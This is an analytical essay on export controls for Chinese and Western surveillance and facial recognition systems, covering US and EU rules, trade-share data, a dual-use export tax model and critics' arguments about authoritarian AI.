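In July 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a narrow rule of roughly the kind Yuchtman advocates. It would have required licences for exports of facial recognition and for many other sales to police forces in the riskiest countries. The department seems to have dropped the proposal within about a year. Governments have adopted other controls since 2019, but few affect what China sells.

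### What governments have adopted or proposed

In October 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime and Megvii. The stated reason is their part in the repression of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. Anyone sending them goods, software or technology under American jurisdiction needs a licence, and officials presume refusal for nearly all items. A committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only unanimously, which probably made Megvii's appeal harder. The listing restricts what Hikvision can buy but does not stop it from selling cameras to any government.

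Since the European Union revised its dual-use regulation in 2021, national authorities have been able to require a licence for cyber-surveillance products that are not on any control list, if the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The regulation defines these products as specially designed for covert surveillance through data from information and telecommunication systems, which fits spyware better than visible street cameras. Under the European Commission's October 2024 guidance, facial recognition qualifies only in some circumstances.

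The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021. Its code of conduct, published in March 2023, commits participating governments to consider human rights when they license exports. The code is voluntary, and China has not joined.

The July 2024 proposal, published in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2024), was more specific. Its rules on buyers would have required exporters to get a licence to sell anything on the Commerce Control List, the main American list of dual-use goods, to "foreign-security end users" in countries that were under a US arms embargo, under a unilateral US embargo, or treated by the US as sponsors of terrorism. The term covered any body with authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, and contractors doing such work, but not fire or ambulance services. Officials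 would have judged each application by the risk of human rights abuse.

The other part concerned the product and applied to a much longer list of countries. The explanatory text describes a control on facial recognition "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning". The draft regulation is broader. It lists facial recognition systems in general, but exempts those that only detect a face or check whether a person may unlock a phone, car or building. A shop's system for spotting known thieves could therefore have needed a licence.

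Commerce had consulted the public on such controls in 2020 and received 22 comments. Eleven supported rules based on the buyer and the use rather than on a list of products. Exporters argued that the technology has so many uses that it is hard to list without restricting harmless sales, and that any list soon goes out of date. Commerce proposed both kinds of rule anyway, and expected them to lead to fewer than 200 licence applications.

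Judging by the department's later agendas, the proposal never became a final rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, listed a proposal to add and remove items controlled "for crime control reasons" among the withdrawals on the spring 2025 agenda. This is probably the facial recognition proposal, because the firm's summary of the 2024 agenda had described a rule due that July in nearly the same words. A companion proposal on military and intelligence buyers stayed on the agenda. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) includes it among the highlights of the spring 2025 agenda. A later summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, apparently from July 2026, also lists it but has nothing on facial recognition. By then Commerce had also postponed a planned control on systems for monitoring telecommunications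 networks, with no action expected within a year.

Yuchtman and his co-authors do not appear to have influenced these measures. The 2019 listing and the EU regulation came before their first draft, dated August 2021. The July 2024 proposal came out five days after their Project Syndicate column, but it developed from the 2020 consultation and cites no academic research.

American policy has since concentrated on other parts of AI. On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on two frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it had lifted them by 1 July, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A rule on advanced chips that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered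 in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### How much of the trade the controls can reach

The database compiled by Yuchtman and his coauthors gives a rough measure of how much trade US controls could reach. Of its 1,488 deals among the 100 largest economies, Chinese companies made 238 (16%), American companies 211 (14%), and companies from other countries 1,039 (about 70%). Even a total ban on American sales would have stopped at most 14% of recorded deals, and the July 2024 proposal was much narrower. Its provision on police buyers, for example, would not have applied to Kuwait, which is not under a US arms embargo.

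The American share is even smaller among autocracies and weak democracies, the buyers that most worry Yuchtman and his co-authors. These countries made about 9% of their purchases from the United States, 26% from China and about 65% from other countries. The figures count deals rather than money and end in 2021, so they are only a guide.

An agreement between only the United States and China would also leave out most sellers. European governments deserve more attention than they get, since Germany ranks second to China in smart-city deals. If national authorities applied the EU regulation to smart-city systems, it could cover more of the trade than an American rule would.

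Limits on a country's own exports don't reduce Chinese sales and may send China more customers. Governments outside China can affect those sales directly by restricting the inputs that Chinese companies buy, or by setting conditions on imports of Chinese products, either alone or through shared standards.

The Entity List and the chip rules restrict inputs. Their drawback is that a supplier's chips go into systems for airports and secret police alike, so a shortage makes every customer's system dearer or worse. In the earlier invented example, a rival makes a system for 22, the buying government values it at 30 and citizens suffer 15 of harm. If input controls raise the rival's cost to 28, the sale still goes ahead and the total loss grows from 7 to 13:

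30 − 28 − 15 = −13

The sale stops only if the cost is above 30. The November 2026 rule may slow the training of very large models, but matching faces for one city takes far less computing power, so I doubt the rule will stop many surveillance deals.

An import rule uses market access as an inducement, which is closer to the approach Yuchtman preferred in 2022. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a post for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, that the companies selling surveillance systems to authoritarian governments also operate in democratic markets. Democracies could admit only suppliers that meet a standard for how they collect data or whom they serve. A company might respond by selling a compliant product to democracies and a different one to everyone else, so a standard for the whole company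 would achieve more than one for the product, though it would be harder to check.

### What economists' model of dual-use trade implies

In *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, Alekseev and Lin (2025) work out how a government should tax exports of goods with military uses. Their model has two countries, each with households that consume and a defence department that buys goods for its military. A country's welfare depends on its consumption and on its military strength relative to the other's. Selling a dual-use good abroad earns money but may strengthen the rival's military. The exporting company ignores this risk, but an export tax can make the company take it into account.

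With the notation simplified, their optimal tax is:

t = [1 + (M_home / M_foreign) · S] / σ

Here t is the tax as a share of the price foreign buyers pay, and S is the share of those sales that goes to the foreign military. M is each country's defence spending. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which foreign demand falls when the price rises by 1%. The 1 in the formula reflects the exporter's power to charge foreigners more, as a monopolist would, and is unrelated to security. The second term is the security correction. In the model, raising the foreign military's costs by 1% is worth as much to the home country as 1% of its own defence budget.

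Suppose σ is 5, the two defence budgets are equal and a fifth of sales go to the foreign military. The ideal tax is then 1.2 / 5, or 24%, compared with 20% for a good with no military use. If foreign buyers can switch suppliers more easily, so that σ is 10, the 24% tax falls to 12%. A government that can only ban a good or leave it unrestricted may choose a ban if the ideal tax is high enough.

Alekseev and Lin then add supply chains to their analysis. They suppose that about 20 cents of each dollar of American chip exports to China may end up with the Chinese military, while 10 cents return to the United States inside electronics, so a tax on the exports also hurts American consumers. In their simulation of a US–China conflict, American export policy became much more powerful when the whole Western coalition took part, and shipping through third countries halved the effect of trade policy.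 Both results fit Yuchtman and his co-authors' concern with joint enforcement.

The paper cites Beraja, Kao and colleagues among earlier studies of trade in security-related goods, but its two-country model has no term for repression. In the model, the exporter restricts sales to protect itself, whereas a police camera sold abroad mostly harms people in the importing country, who don't count in the exporter's welfare. Applied unchanged, the formula would treat the camera like any consumer product.

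The logic carries over only if the exporting government gives some weight to foreign citizens. Let w be that weight, from 0 to 1. Let s be the share of sales that goes to repressive users, h the harm per unit sold to them, p the price, and d the share of lost sales that rivals replace. Selling one more unit brings in extra revenue of p(1 − 1/σ). It costs c to make and adds harm that the government values at w · s · h · (1 − d). Setting the revenue equal to these costs, and writing the tax as (p − c) / p, gives:

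t = 1/σ + w · s · h · (1 − d) / p

Suppose σ is 5, 40% of sales go to repressive users, and the harm is worth half the price. A government that fully counts the harm would set a tax of 40% if rivals replaced none of the lost sales, and 24% if they replaced 80%. A government that gave foreign citizens no weight would set a tax of 20% in either case.

The comparison with military goods leaves out that a country has its own reasons not to arm an enemy but may have none to protect another country's dissidents. China's government would have little motive to add the correction. Exporters would have a selfish reason to do so only if the spread of autocracy eventually hurt them too.

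### Objections to the proposal

Triolo and Mozur questioned the research directly at the 2022 CSIS event, but they mostly questioned its findings about China, not a policy on trade. The critics below made broader arguments about surveillance exports or authoritarian AI. These arguments bear on whether regulating the trade would do any good, though they were not replies to Yuchtman and his co-authors.

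The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens has argued that controls on supply overlook demand from buyers. Many governments want cameras because they have real problems with crime, and some want cameras to help them stay in power, so refusing one sale does not remove their reason to buy. Carrozza and colleagues also note interest from democratic and semi-democratic governments such as those of Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka.

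But demand for surveillance matters less when a government can't build the systems itself. China built its system over decades, on top of neighbourhood committees and local officials who already watched the population. Carrozza and colleagues think that imported packages give aspiring autocrats a shortcut, and that such systems are hard to remove once they are connected to national identity databases. This is a reason to act before the first sale, even in weak democracies that have not yet misused the technology, though doing so requires agreement among sellers.

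Eddie Yang (not Yuchtman's co-author David Y. Yang) doubts that repression produces good data, because people who fear punishment hide their views and AI trained on what they write learns less. Using an experiment and data on Chinese censorship, he found that AI became less accurate at censoring where there was already more censorship and repression. The drop was larger in crises, and more data did not easily fix it. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* quotes the abstract of his paper.

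Yang's result applies more to software that guesses loyalty than to software that recognises people, so it is a weaker challenge than it seems to the claim that police data helped Chinese companies improve. Fear can lead citizens to write something false, but it doesn't change the faces that cameras record, unless people wear masks. Yang also found that the existence of the free world can help AI censor better. If so, regulators may also need to consider data from open societies, which controls on exporting cameras or software wouldn't cover.

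Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better data can't remove one problem with predicting who is dangerous. The state has to choose a threshold for flagging people, and a low one sweeps up innocent people and provokes anger, while a high one misses opponents. Because serious opponents are rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. In their example, a 99% accurate system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It flags nearly all ten, but also about 10,000 others, so only about one alert in a thousand is correct.

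The example is a strong argument against prediction, but much police facial recognition checks faces against a list. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves say that AI is far more reliable at confirming the identity of someone already on file. If police compare a million passers-by with a blacklist of 300 people, the software makes 300 million comparisons. One false match per ten million comparisons would produce about 30 false alarms, few enough for officers to check. One per 100,000 would produce 3,000. Whether such a system is usable can therefore depend on its accuracy, which the police data may have improved.

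Innocent people whom police stop because of a system's errors are also outsiders to the sale, so a bad system can cause a great deal of harm while doing little for the ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian do not oppose controls, and they recommend tracking where advanced chips go. But they give good reason to discount claims that buying surveillance AI makes a regime secure. They point to the 2022 protests in China and to Iran, where street cameras did not prevent mass protests and the regime relied on extreme violence.

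Protest has kept rising in China, according to monitoring that Carrozza and colleagues cite, but the weather test in *AI-tocracy* suggests that there would have been more of it without surveillance.

Steven Feldstein, whose 2019 report gave Yuchtman and his co-authors their starting list of deals, argues that AI's political effects are more mixed. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) write that AI has spread repression to more countries, and that the average score on a measure of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. But they add that the same technologies help citizens organise and expose corruption. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones and social media accounts forced leaders from office.

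For trade policy, the useful distinction is between products. Requiring a licence for police face-matching systems would not affect protesters' phones, whereas a broad restriction on AI could deprive both police and protesters of tools. That favours a narrow rule, but Feldstein and Joshi also describe a change that would weaken one. Security forces can use AI to search messages, bank records and location data much faster than by hand, and poorer states are becoming able to afford such tools as prices fall.

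General-purpose models can do some of this work, and Anastasopoulos and Lian note that many widely available open models come from companies in authoritarian countries. A government can download one without making a purchase that an export official could review. Exporters, worried about their own sales, warned in 2020 that control lists go out of date, and they were probably right. A rule based on the buyer and the use would last longer than a list of facial recognition products, but it would also need a seller to hold responsible.
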